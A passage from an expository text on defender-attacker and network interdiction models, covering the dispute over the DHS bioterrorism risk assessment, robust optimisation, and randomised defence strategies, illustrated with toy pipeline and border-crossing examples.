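Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found a similar reversal in *Nature plays with dice*, for a defender who divides a budget among several sites, where each dollar spent at a site reduces the damage there by a fixed amount. The defender should concentrate the money where it reduces damage most if attacks are chance events, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the attacker is strategic.

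For example, suppose two sites would each suffer damage of 12, and each million dollars spent on protecting a site reduces its damage by 1 at the first site and by 2 at the second. If a random event is equally likely to hit either site, a defender with 3 million should spend it all on the second. That leaves damage of 12 and 6, an average of 9, but an attacker would hit the first site and do 12. Spending 2 million on the first site and 1 million on the second leaves 10 at both, so no attack can do more than 10.

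### The bioterrorism assessment

Supporters of the two approaches disagreed publicly over a US government study of bioterrorism. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) assessed the risk from the deliberate release of each of 28 biological agents. It used an event tree, which breaks an attack into successive steps. Experts supplied probabilities for the steps, including the terrorists' own decisions.

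A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the method and in 2008 advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the problems the committee found. Some were problems in how DHS had carried out the assessment. For instance, it had reported only relative risks, which hid the size of the probabilities and consequences. The committee also objected in principle to basing the probabilities on past events, because terrorists look ahead and adjust to any weakness they see. It wrote that in a problem this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

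The committee wanted DHS to explore other models alongside event trees. One of its three suggestions was a three-stage model of defence, attack and response. Gerald Brown, who co-wrote the attacker-defender papers, sat on the committee.

Replying to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) denied that its method ignored the fact that terrorists are intelligent. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered terrorists' aims and decision processes, so the probabilities already allowed for a thinking adversary. DHS also objected that models in which terrorists maximise damage assume that they know, at the start of a long technical project, which choices will do the most harm at the end. According to DHS, the US government had spent a decade on such predictions and still could not always make them accurately. DHS added that a realistic model would need data on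 the consequences that terrorists expect, and that those data did not exist.

The objection about knowledge is stronger for biological weapons than for pipelines, because anyone who knows the five pipelines' capacities can find the worst pair of strikes by hand. DHS's defence of its experts is less convincing, because probabilities that account for current defences are not enough for choosing new ones. The experts would have to supply a new set of probabilities for every defence under consideration, which is feasible for five pipelines but not for the billions of possible plans on a grid with 69 components.

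### What the attacker might find out

Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had polled risk experts for DHS during the dispute, published a fuller defence of probabilities in 2010 with three co-authors, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the assessment. Their central claim was that every probability depends on the assessor's current knowledge, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally in this respect from natural hazards or engineering failures. Brown and Cox (2011) quote this claim and try to refute it in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*.

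There is a good case for treating attacks as chance events. A defender who doesn't know where terrorists will strike still has to act, and can still judge some attacks more likely than others. Brown and Cox grant that this logic seems impeccable for a single decision-maker, but they object that the attacker also makes decisions and may use information the defender lacks.

Some of their examples assume that the attacker learns the results of the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who sees the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they are too likely to fail. The attacker then chooses the middle one, so any ranking is wrong. Another attacker might trust the experts and try whatever they think is most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then be just as accurate as theirs.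 DHS could guard against both problems by keeping its rankings secret.

Secrecy doesn't help in another of their examples, where the attacker does some research. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. The attacker can try only one and wants only to succeed. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender does nothing. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both.

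| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker can do no research | Expected deaths if the attacker can find out whether B will work |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Without research, the attacker chooses B, so the defender should concentrate on B. With research, there is a 40% chance that the attacker discovers B won't work and switches to A. Splitting the defence then saves more lives in expectation (576,000) than concentrating on B (540,000). If the research could only move the estimate for B to 40% or 80%, and the estimate for A to 25% or 35%, the attacker would choose B whatever the result, and the defender should again concentrate on B.

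A probabilistic analyst who knew about the research would give B a probability of 0.6 and A 0.4, and would also recommend splitting. Brown and Cox accept this. They say the fault lies in leaving out what the attacker may learn, not in using expert probabilities as such, and that decision trees or game trees can include what the attacker may learn.

The remaining disagreement is about what analysts can know. In a letter replying to the article, Ezell wrote that intelligence analysts obviously do consider terrorists' knowledge. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they don't have. They pointed to invented figures for two types of attack, which elite and ordinary terrorists carry out with different success:

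| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type B attacks are about twice as likely as type A attacks to succeed for either group. In the totals, though, type A seems four times as likely to succeed, only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. A defender who has only the totals would therefore strengthen defences against type A. If the new defences push everyone towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

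The attacker's patience can distort the vulnerability figure in a similar way. If the chance of success changes from day to day, a patient attacker will wait for a better day than an impatient one. The probability of success "given an attack" therefore depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait, as well as on the target.

Ezell complained that nobody had shown that methods built on such toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads real defenders.

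The two sides also disagreed about how well experts forecast. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 research on political forecasting as evidence that expert probabilities are slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military project for predicting crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. An evaluation that Brown and Cox quote found that a naive model could come close to that accuracy by relying mainly on recent history. Such a model can score well while missing every new outbreak of conflict, which is a serious weakness in a defender's forecasts. However, neither Tetlock's research nor the military project concerns predictions of which target terrorists will choose.

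For a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit the known facts, then chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the research example, that means splitting the defence. Splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can do no research, but 36,000 fewer if the attacker can investigate B. A defender who wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore split only if the chance of such research is above 62.5%, and so still needs a probability for it.

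### How far the worst-case guarantee goes

Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers may pose less of a threat, but in this example, being able to test both plans rather than neither raises the expected number of deaths from 600,000 to 720,000 when there are no defences. Testing reduces the number of attacks, because there is a 28% chance that neither plan will work and no attack takes place, but every attack that does take place succeeds.

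That fits Brown and colleagues' argument that the defender "can suffer no worse" against an attacker who falls short of the one in the model. The model calculates the most damage that any attack on its list can do, so a real attack on that list can't do more, whether it comes from a brilliant planner, a confused one or chance. With B1 hardened, at least 2 units reach the city after the loss of any two pipelines, even if the cause is an accident.

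The guarantee holds even if real terrorists are less clever than the model's attacker, which answers part of DHS's objection. Alderson and colleagues (2015) describe the attacker as a way to find the worst losses, not as a model of how any particular group makes decisions. They say it could equally represent a terrorist, Mother Nature or bad luck.

But the guarantee fails if the list omits a possible attack. If the list contains only single strikes, the owner hardens A1 and has no protection against two strikes. If it covers only attacks on pipelines, it leaves out the hub, where a single strike stops the flow no matter which pipeline the owner has hardened.

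Deciding which attacks to consider requires a judgement about likelihood. In 2005, Brown and colleagues wrote that planners should prepare for what is possible rather than what they subjectively judge to be likely. Alderson and colleagues acknowledge that the worst possible attack might destroy every component, so they study the worst case within a chosen limit. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2006 that ten simultaneous attacks on a region's electrical substations may be a conservative limit, because it is hard to believe that terrorists could manage more. Choosing such a limit is a judgement about probability, although a much simpler one than an event tree requires. Some models also assign probabilities to the attacker's budget.

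Setting a very high limit can leave the model unable to rank the owner's options. In the pipeline example, no single hardening keeps any oil flowing against three strikes, so the model gives no reason to prefer one pipeline to another. Overestimating by even one strike can lead to the wrong choice. If the owner hardens B1 in preparation for two strikes and the attacker makes only one, 4 units get through. That is more than the 2 guaranteed against two strikes, but hardening A1 would have let 5 through.

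The guarantee also doesn't show whether hardening is worth the money. Suppose repairs take ten days, so that hardening B1 saves 20 units of oil in the worst two-strike attack. If there is a 1% chance of such an attack during the pipeline's life, the expected saving is 0.2 units. Hardening B1 is the best choice in the worst-case model whether the chance is 1% or 50%, so an owner who could spend the money on something else needs at least a rough estimate of the probability.

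To choose between hardening A1 and B1, the owner needs only a very rough estimate of how likely an attack is. Let $q$ be the probability that a loss of two pipelines would be due to a perfectly planned attack rather than an accident. Hardening A1 leaves an average of $5.2(1-q)$ units, and hardening B1 leaves $4.9(1-q)+2q$. Hardening B1 is therefore better if $q$ is more than about 13%.

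## What if the attacker's budget or success is uncertain?

Even an owner who expects a deliberate attack may not know how many strikes to prepare for or how many will succeed. The simplest way to handle an unknown number of strikes is to solve the model for a range of budgets, as Brown and colleagues advise. The table shows how many units a day still reach the city in the pipeline example.

| Strikes | Nothing hardened | A1 hardened | B1 hardened |
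|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column is a trade-off curve between the attacker's effort and the flow that remains. Royset and Wood calculate such curves for the interdictor. An attack belongs on the curve if no other attack lowers either the effort or the remaining flow without raising the other. A commander can then judge whether another sortie is worth the risk, which is hard to build into the model. With nothing hardened, the first strike stops 6 units of flow, the second stops 4 more and a third stops no more.

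The gains don't always shrink like this. The curve that Royset and Wood plot for a grid of 20 by 40 nodes isn't convex, so in places an extra unit of resource achieves more than the one before it. A planner who calculated a few points and drew straight lines between them would misjudge the values in between.

The two hardening curves cross, so the owner has to weigh the two budgets. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the chances that the attacker has one strike and two. Hardening A1 leaves an average of $5q_1$ units, and hardening B1 leaves $4q_1+2q_2$. A1 is better if

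$$5q_1>4q_1+2q_2,\quad\text{that is,}\quad q_1>2q_2.$$

If the attacker will make either one or two strikes, the owner should harden A1 only when the chance of a single strike is above 2/3. Larger budgets don't affect the choice, because three strikes stop the flow either way.

This calculation treats every unit of oil as equally valuable. If the first 2 units keep hospitals running and are each worth three times as much as any other unit, the threshold rises from 2/3 to 6/7, because hardening B1 saves exactly those units from a two-strike attack.

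The calculation also assumes that only the owner is unsure of the budget. But an attacker may have to make the first strike without knowing whether a second will be possible. Starting with A1 leaves 4 units, or 2 after a second strike, while starting with B1 leaves 5, or none after a second strike. With the same four numbers as before, the attacker should start with A1 only if the chance of having no second strike is above 2/3.

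### Strikes that can fail

A known number of strikes can still do an unknown amount of damage. Cormican (1995), in *Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems*, let each strike either destroy its target or fail completely. Cormican and colleagues published the model three years later. The interdictor minimises the expected maximum flow:

$$\min_{x\in X}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_y\; v(y)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le y_k\le u_k(1-I_kx_k).$$

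Here $I_k$ is 1 if a strike on arc $k$ would succeed and 0 if it would fail. The operator reroutes after seeing which strikes worked, so the maximisation is inside the average.

In the pipeline example, suppose the attacker has two strikes, each of which succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the other, and may aim both at the same pipeline. Two strikes on A1 destroy it with probability $1-(1-p)^2=2p-p^2$, so the expected loss is

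$$6(2p-p^2)=12p-6p^2.$$

One strike each on B1 and B2 costs the city 5 units for each success, an expected loss of $10p$. No other pair of strikes beats the better of these two attacks. The attacker should therefore hit A1 twice if

$$12p-6p^2>10p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p<\tfrac13,$$

and should hit B1 and B2 if $p$ is higher. An attacker whose strikes usually fail does better to make sure of the largest pipeline than to gamble on two successes.

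The best single hardening changes at the same point, from A1 when $p$ is below 1/3 to B1 when it is above. If the owner hardens A1, the attacker hits B1 and B2, and the expected loss is $10p$. If the owner hardens B1, the attacker hits A1 twice when $p$ is below 2/3, for an expected loss of $12p-6p^2$, and hits A1 and A2 when $p$ is above 2/3, for an expected loss of $8p$.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | Best attack if nothing is hardened | Expected flow, A1 hardened | Expected flow, B1 hardened |
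|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A1 twice | 8.00 | 7.84 |
| 1/3 | either | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.5 | B1 and B2 | 5.00 | 5.50 |
| 0.8 | B1 and B2 | 2.00 | 3.60 |
| 1 | B1 and B2 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

At least in this network, wrongly assuming a perfect attacker is a much less serious mistake than wrongly assuming a weak one. An owner who assumes that strikes never fail hardens B1. If $p$ turns out to be below 1/3, that is the wrong pipeline, but the city loses at most a sixth of a unit a day on average as a result. An owner who assumes a weak attacker and hardens A1 can lose up to 2 units.

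The threshold holds only if the strikes succeed or fail independently. If one cause, such as bad weather, makes both strikes succeed or both fail, a second strike on A1 adds nothing. The attacker should then hit B1 and B2 whatever the value of $p$, and the owner should harden B1.

It also matters whether the attacker can see the result of the first strike before aiming the second. With A1 hardened, this knowledge is useless and the expected loss is still $10p$. With B1 hardened, the attacker starts with A1, moves on to A2 if the strike works, and tries A1 again if it doesn't. The expected loss is then

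$$p(6+2p)+(1-p)\,6p=12p-4p^2,$$

and the owner should harden A1 for any $p$ below 1/2 instead of 1/3.

### Bounds from averages

A larger network can have too many outcomes to list. Cormican's test network had 84 possible targets, which allows $2^{84}$ combinations of success and failure, or about 2 followed by 25 zeros. Cormican and colleagues avoid listing them by using Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a function's values is at least its value at the average point if the function curves upward, and at most that value if it curves downward.

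The flow problem's optimal value is a concave function of the $I_k$ if a successful strike removes an arc's capacity. It is convex if a successful strike instead imposes a penalty of 1 for each unit sent along the arc, as in the second section's merged program. The two versions agree when every $I_k$ is 0 or 1, but they differ at the averages in between. Replacing each $I_k$ with its average therefore gives an upper bound on the expected maximum flow in the capacity version and a lower bound in the penalty version.

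Suppose strikes on A1 and B1 each succeed half the time. The flow is 10 if both fail, 5 if only the strike on B1 succeeds, and 4 in the other two cases, for an average of 5.75. In the capacity version, each target keeps half its capacity, so 7 units can enter the hub and 7.5 can leave it, and the upper bound is 7. In the penalty version, the operator sends all 10 units and incurs a penalty of half a unit for each of the 6 units in A1 and the 5 in B1, so the lower bound is 10 − 5.5 = 4.5.

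To close the gap, the computer sorts the outcomes into groups and averages within each group. Two groups are enough here, one where the strike on A1 succeeds and one where it fails. Both bounds are 4 in one group and 7.5 in the other, and the average is exactly 5.75.

The full method repeats four steps:

1. Find the attack with the smallest lower bound.
2. Calculate the upper bound for that attack.
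3. Stop if the best upper bound so far is close enough to the lower bound.
4. Otherwise, split the group of outcomes that contributes most to the gap.

Cormican tested this method on a network of 100 nodes and 180 arcs, with strikes that succeed half the time. With three strikes, the method took eight rounds and 24 seconds, and with six it took 31 rounds and nearly 25 minutes on a workstation of the time. In both cases, the best attack differed by one target from the best attack when strikes never fail. For three strikes, a planner who halved the capacity of each target would have predicted a flow of 165, when the true average was 162.5. That error is small, but one of the three strikes would have been aimed at the wrong target.

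Random sampling is an alternative to splitting. *Reformulation and Sampling to Solve a Stochastic Network Interdiction Problem* (2006) turns the same problem into a single mixed-integer program that a computer can solve in pieces.

Cormican also handled uncertain capacity by averaging over scenarios. In one illustration, three agencies estimate the cocaine traffic on an air route at 10, 20 and 0 kilograms a month, and a planner gives these estimates weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The model finds the attack that does best on weighted average across the three cases. Planning for the average estimate of 11.5 kilograms would mean preparing for a level of traffic that no agency expects.

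### Protection that can fail

Hardening, like a strike, can fail. Affar and Medal (2024), in *A Successive Refinement Algorithm for Tri-Level Stochastic Defender-Attacker Problems*, let the chance of losing an arc depend on how much each side commits to it. In their example, each side has six units of resource and can put up to two on any arc. An arc with two units of protection fails a third of the time against one unit of attack and half the time against two.

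A standard three-stage model, which assumes that hardening always works, puts all six units of protection on three arcs and predicts a flow of 30 after the worst attack. If protection can fail, the attacker's best response to that plan leaves an expected flow of 10. Affar and Medal's model spreads the six units over five arcs, which leaves an expected flow of about 19.7.

Some of that gain may come from finer choices rather than from allowing for failure, because the standard model could give an arc only two units or none, while the new one could also give it a single unit. It still makes sense that allowing for failure would help. If hardening is assumed to be perfect, the attacker is expected to avoid protected arcs, so the defender has no reason to keep anything in reserve in case those arcs fail.

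These problems are hard because the owner's decisions change the probabilities. Affar and Medal adapt the splitting method of Cormican and colleagues. Their version was up to 66 times faster than solving a single program that lists every outcome, on problems that both approaches could solve.

### Smugglers with unknown routes

Border police may not know who they are trying to stop. Between 1995 and 2007, countries of the former Soviet Union reported to the United Nations nearly 300 attempts at nuclear smuggling, according to the University of Texas at Austin. In the detector models that Morton, Pan and their colleagues developed, the police know only the probabilities of the smuggler's possible origins and destinations. Nehme adds other unknowns, such as the mass of the nuclear material.

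Once the police have placed their detectors, chance determines which smuggler $\omega$ appears, and that smuggler takes the safest path. If $h(x,\omega)$ is the smuggler's chance of getting through, the police solve

$$\min_{x\in X}\;\sum_{\omega}P(\omega)\,h(x,\omega).$$

Logarithms don't work for an average over several smugglers, as an earlier section showed, so the model has to use the probabilities themselves. For each smuggler, let $\pi_i$ be the best chance of getting from node $i$ to the destination undetected, with $\pi=1$ at the destination. If arc $k$ runs from $i$ to $j$, and a detector lowers the chance of crossing it undetected from $p_k$ to $q_k$, the limits are

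$$\pi_i\ge p_k\pi_j-(p_k-q_k)x_k\quad\text{and}\quad\pi_i\ge q_k\pi_j.$$

Without a detector, $x_k=0$ and the first limit is stricter. With a detector, the second is at least as strict, because $\pi_j$ can't exceed 1. Both limits are linear, so minimising the weighted sum of the $\pi$ values at the origins gives a mixed-integer program. Each possible smuggler has a separate set of labels, but all smugglers face the same set of detectors.

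For example, suppose a border has three crossings and the police have two detectors. A smuggler who starts in the north can use the North or Middle crossing, and one who starts in the south can use South or Middle. Without a detector, the chance of getting through is 0.8 at North and South and 0.7 at Middle. A detector cuts that chance to 0.2 at any crossing.

| Detectors at | Northern smuggler gets through | Southern smuggler gets through | Average if both are equally likely |
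|---|---|---|---|
| North and Middle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Middle and South | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| North and South | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the two smugglers are equally likely, the police should close off one completely and ignore the other. If they put detectors at the two most attractive crossings instead, both smugglers will go to Middle.

### Averages and worst cases

The police might instead want the best guarantee against either smuggler. North and South then becomes the right choice, because it holds both to 0.7, while each of the other plans lets one of them through with a chance of 0.8. This is a robust objective. It replaces the average with the worst case and needs no probabilities:

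$$\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{\omega}\;h(x,\omega).$$

A distributionally robust objective, which is what Brown and Cox recommend for attack probabilities, is a compromise between the two. It minimises the average under the worst distribution in a credible set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\sum_{\omega}P(\omega)\,h(x,\omega).$$

This is the expected-value objective if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains a single distribution and the robust objective if it contains every distribution. Suppose the police believe that the chance of a northern smuggler is between 0.4 and 0.6. With detectors at North and Middle, the average chance of getting through is at most 0.56, so that plan still beats North and South. If the police widen the range evenly around 0.5, North and South becomes the better choice only when the range extends below 1/6 and above 5/6. Rough probabilities are therefore enough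 here, and without any, the police would choose a much more cautious plan.

Tossing a coin can also help. If the police choose at random between North and Middle and Middle and South, either smuggler gets through half the time on average, even though the smuggler sees the detectors before choosing a crossing. The coin protects the police against their own ignorance of where the smuggler will start, as long as the starting point doesn't depend on the result. (Keeping the result secret as well would have a different benefit, which belongs to the next section.)

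In *The value of randomized strategies in distributionally robust risk averse network interdiction*, Sadana and Delage (2020) study how much randomising helps a risk-averse interdictor in flow networks with uncertain capacities. In their tests, a fixed plan was often the best. Where randomising helped, it improved the interdictor's objective by 4% on average.

Their interdictor is also averse to risk and minimises the conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. This can change the target even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. In the pipeline example with two strikes that each succeed half the time, hitting B1 and B2 leaves 5 units on average, against 5.5 for hitting A1 twice. In the half of outcomes that are worst for the attacker, however, hitting B1 and B2 leaves 10 or 5 units with equal probability, an average of 7.5, while hitting A1 twice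 leaves 10 or 4, an average of 7. A cautious attacker would therefore choose A1, although $p$ is above 1/3.

Park and Bansal (2024), in *Stackelberg Games with k-Submodular Function under Distributional Risk-Receptiveness and Robustness*, warn that a defender who assumes a cautious attacker may be unprepared for one who gambles, so they also solve the attacker's problem under the most favourable distribution in the set. Suppose the pipeline attacker knows only that $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.6. A cautious attacker plans for 0.2 and hits A1 twice, while a gambler plans for 0.6 and hits B1 and B2.

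An owner who applies the robust objective to the success of strikes returns to the original model. The worst outcome of any attack is that every strike succeeds, so $p$ no longer affects the decision and the owner hardens B1 against two strikes.

Uncertainty about capacities can make the robust problem much harder, because the interdictor must guard against many possible networks at once. Chauhan, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Maximum Flow Network Interdiction Considering Uncertainties in Arc Capacity*, allow for errors both in capacities and in the resources that attacks consume. In simulations, their plans left maximum flows up to 89.5% lower than plans that ignored uncertainty, but this maximum is a poor guide to the usual benefit. Rezaei and Wei (2026), in *Robust Network Enhancement*, point out that Chauhan and colleagues solve an easier problem that gives an upper bound,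 because the original was too difficult.

Rezaei and Wei instead simplify the uncertainty by letting each component's value vary separately within its own range, even if the values could not all be low at once. The worst case is then the lowest value for each component, which removes a stage from the problem. The resulting plan is more cautious than necessary, but only to a limited extent. If no value can be off by more than 20%, the plan is no more cautious than an exact plan for a target 20% higher. In tests on spanning trees, which are networks with exactly one route between any two nodes, the method's solutions stayed close to the exact ones.

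### One plan for many possible networks

For drug routes, even the list of arcs is a guess. Gupta and colleagues began with an earlier study's network of 156 places and 1,006 links across six Central American countries, with Colombia as the source and Mexico as the destination. They considered the evidence for the links weak. They also had estimates of trafficking volumes for 22 regions, but no capacities for any link. Many different networks could fit such data, so they generated a large number of them:

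1. They filled in missing regional volumes by averaging those of neighbouring regions.
2. They removed links longer than a limit of between 500 and 2,000 kilometres, put some back at random with a preference for shorter ones, and added short links until the source could reach every place and every place could reach the destination.
3. They used a linear program to find flows that matched the regional volumes as closely as possible, and took the flow on each link as its capacity.

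Varying the settings gave 2,560 networks. Gupta and colleagues kept the 230 whose flows differed from the known regional volumes by no more than 50% on average, which is a generous definition of a match. They then looked for one set of places to block that would minimise the largest flow left in any of the 230:

$$\min_{S}\;\max_{i=1,\dots,230}\;F_i(S).$$

Here $S$ is the set of blocked places and $F_i(S)$ is the maximum flow that remains in network $i$.

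They also calculated the best plan for each network separately. When the police can block only a few places, these plans have little in common, but they become more alike as the budget grows. A plan fitted to one network could therefore be badly wrong if the real network is another of the 230. At low budgets, the robust plan left flows within the range that the separate plans achieved on their own networks. At higher budgets, it did worse than the separate plans because it had to work on all the networks.

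Gupta and colleagues call the robust plan near-optimal, but being within that range is a weak test. If the best separate plans leave 20% of the flow in one network and 60% in another, a robust plan that leaves 55% in both is within the range but performs poorly in the first. A more useful test would apply a plan fitted to one network to the other 229 and compare the results with those of the robust plan. Gupta and colleagues leave comparisons with single-network plans to future work, so nobody yet knows how much the police would gain from the robust plan.

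The choice of which networks to include also matters most when resources are scarce. When the police could block only five places, including more of the 2,560 networks noticeably changed how well the robust plan worked. The difference was small when they could block 110 places, which is more than two thirds of the map.

The study sets each link's capacity equal to its estimated flow, which probably makes interdiction look more effective than it is. Every link is full before the police act, so traffickers have no unused capacity to switch to. Real routes may have plenty of unused capacity, and police who meet the same traffickers repeatedly might learn where it is.

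## What if the attacker cannot see the defences?

In the hardening models, the attacker sees what the owner has protected and strikes somewhere else. A real attacker may see much less. In the pipeline example with one hardening and one strike, the owner's best plan depends on what the attacker can see:

| What the attacker sees | Owner's best plan | Units a day that reach the city |
|---|---|---|
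| Which pipeline the owner hardened | A1 | 5 |
| Only the probabilities from which the owner drew it | A1 with probability 7/17, B1 and B2 with probability 5/17 each | 6.47 on average |
| Nothing, and the attacker expects no defence | A1 | 10 |

In the last case, the attacker strikes A1 because that would do the most damage if the network were undefended, and the strike fails. Hardening A1 works only if the attacker doesn't anticipate it. An attacker who can't see the defences but guesses that A1 is hardened will strike B1, and 5 units get through. An owner who expects that will harden B1 instead, so the attacker should go back to A1. An attacker who guesses any fixed choice can exploit it, so the owner does better to choose at random which one to harden.

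### Choosing the odds

Game theorists call a single option, such as hardening A1, a pure strategy. A mixed strategy gives each option a probability, and the player draws one option by lot. Suppose the owner hardens A1 with probability $a$ and B1 and B2 with probability $b$ each. A strike on A1 leaves 10 units if the owner hardened it and 4 if not, for an average of $4+6a$. A strike on B1 or B2 leaves $5+5b$ on average. An attacker who knows the odds will choose the target with the lower average. Because $a+2b=1$, the owner can raise one average only by lowering the other, so the best odds make them equal:

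$$4+6(1-2b)=5+5b,\quad\text{so}\quad b=\tfrac{5}{17},\quad a=\tfrac{7}{17}.$$

Both averages are then $5+25/17=110/17$, or about 6.47. The owner never needs to harden A2 or A3, because a strike on either leaves 8 units anyway.

The attacker can also randomise, striking A1 with probability 5/17 and B1 and B2 with probability 6/17 each. If the owner hardens A1, the average flow is $(5\times10+12\times5)/17=110/17$, or about 6.47. If the owner hardens B1, it is $(5\times4+6\times10+6\times5)/17$, which is also 110/17. The attacker can therefore hold the average to 6.47 whatever the owner does, and this is the same average that the owner can guarantee. Neither side can do better by changing only its own probabilities, so this pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

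The two guarantees meet in every zero-sum game with a finite number of options, as John von Neumann's minimax theorem states. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains, the other loses. Let $F_{ij}$ be the flow if the owner hardens pipeline $i$ and the attacker strikes pipeline $j$, and let $p_i$ and $q_j$ be the probabilities of those choices. Then

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\,\sum_{i,j}p_iq_jF_{ij}=\min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,\sum_{i,j}p_iq_jF_{ij}.$$

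The left side gives the value when the owner announces the odds and the attacker replies, and the right side gives the value when the attacker announces first. Since the two values are equal, the owner loses nothing by publishing the odds. The Stackelberg solution, with the owner leading, gives the same average flow as the Nash equilibrium of a game in which both sides choose at once.

The result of the draw must stay secret, though. If the attacker learns it, 5 units get through when the owner has hardened A1 and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4.41, which is worse than hardening A1 openly. In this example, drawing lots is better if the chance of a leak is below 5/7.

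A secret draw also makes the attacker's budget less important. Against two strikes, the best probabilities are 3/11 for A1 and 4/11 each for B1 and B2. The table shows the average flow after the most damaging attack by someone who knows the probabilities of the draw but not its result.

| Defence | One strike | Two strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A1, visible | 5 | 0 |
| B1, visible | 4 | 2 |
| Best odds for one strike | 6.47 | 2.94 |
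| Best odds for two strikes | 5.64 | 3.64 |

Either set of odds beats the best visible hardening, whether the attacker has one strike or two. An owner who doesn't know the attacker's budget has to guess between A1 and B1 if the attacker can see the choice, but a wrong guess matters much less if the attacker can't.

However, these figures are averages. With the best odds for one strike, a strike on A1 leaves only 4 units 10 times out of 17. An owner who must deliver at least 5 units every day should harden A1, and might as well do it openly.

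### When there is nothing to hide

Secrecy is valuable here because the owner can't partly harden each of several pipelines. It doesn't help in the earlier two-site example, where the defender can divide the budget in any proportion. There, the defender can hold the damage to 10 even if the attacker sees the plan, and an attacker who doesn't see it can still guarantee average damage of 10 by choosing the first site with probability 2/3.

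According to Nehme, the order of moves makes no difference whenever each side can divide its effort freely and extra effort brings steady or diminishing returns. He cites a model by Powell in which the defender spends on the most valuable target until it is no more attractive to the attacker than the next, then on both, and so on. If both sides place the same value on each target, the result is the same whether or not the attacker sees the spending. Drawing lots makes an indivisible defence behave like a divisible one, so hardening A1 with probability 7/17 is like giving it 7/17 of a hardening.

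The same thing happens with delays. In the route example, a visible checkpoint forces a trip of 12 hours. Splitting the checkpoint, with three quarters on Route 1 and a quarter on Route 2, gave 13 hours, but this was only an upper bound. If the interdictor instead uses those fractions as probabilities to choose one route for the checkpoint, and hides the choice, the traveller's trip takes 13 hours on average whichever route they take.

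*Network Interdiction under Uncertainty* (Holzmann, 2019) studies this kind of game on general networks. The interdictor first commits to a set of probabilities. The traveller sees these probabilities, as a regular fare-dodger might learn how often inspectors check each line, and picks the path with the lowest expected cost. The interdictor may hit the same arc more than once. The problem is strongly NP-hard both when each further hit adds more delay than the one before and when each adds less.

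### Where to inspect

In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction* (Washburn and Wood, 1995), an evader chooses a path and an interdictor chooses one arc to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. If the evader crosses the inspected arc $k$, the interdictor detects the evader with known probability $p_k$. The interdictor is a simplified version of the US and allied forces trying to stop drugs and the chemicals used to make them in Latin America and the Caribbean.

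A network can have far too many paths to list, but the solution needs only a maximum flow. Let $y_k$ be the probability that the evader's path includes arc $k$. An inspection there succeeds with probability $p_ky_k$. To keep the chance of detection at or below $v$ wherever the interdictor inspects, the evader needs

$$y_k\le\frac{v}{p_k}\quad\text{for every arc } k.$$

The probabilities $y_k$ behave like a flow of one unit from the origin to the destination, since the evader has to leave every intermediate node he enters. So the evader wants the smallest $v$ for which a network with capacities $v/p_k$ can carry one unit. If $F$ is the maximum flow when the capacities are $1/p_k$, the smallest $v$ is $1/F$.

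The interdictor finds the minimum cut in the same network and inspects one of its arcs, choosing arc $k$ with probability $1/(p_kF)$. These probabilities add up to 1 because the cut's capacity equals $F$. Every path crosses the cut, and each crossing is detected with probability $p_k\times 1/(p_kF)=1/F$. The interdictor can therefore guarantee a detection probability of at least $1/F$, which is also the most the evader has to accept.

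Suppose the five pipelines are roads, and that an inspection catches the evader 20% of the time on A1, A2 or A3, 50% of the time on B1, and 25% of the time on B2. The capacities $1/p_k$ are 5, 5, 5, 2 and 4. The smallest cut is B1 and B2, with capacity 6, so the chance of detection is 1/6. The interdictor should inspect B1 a third of the time and B2 two thirds of the time. B2 gets more inspections because they work less well there, and the evader would otherwise prefer it.

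#### Hidden detectors at a border

Hiding the detectors also helps the police in the previous section's example of a border with three crossings. With two visible detectors and a smuggler who is equally likely to start in the north or the south, the average chance of getting through is at least 0.5. If the detectors are hidden, the police can lower this to 0.39 by leaving one crossing unwatched at random, choosing North or South with probability 5/16 each and Middle with probability 6/16. A northern smuggler then has a 0.39 chance at either North or Middle, and a southern smuggler has the same chance at South or Middle.

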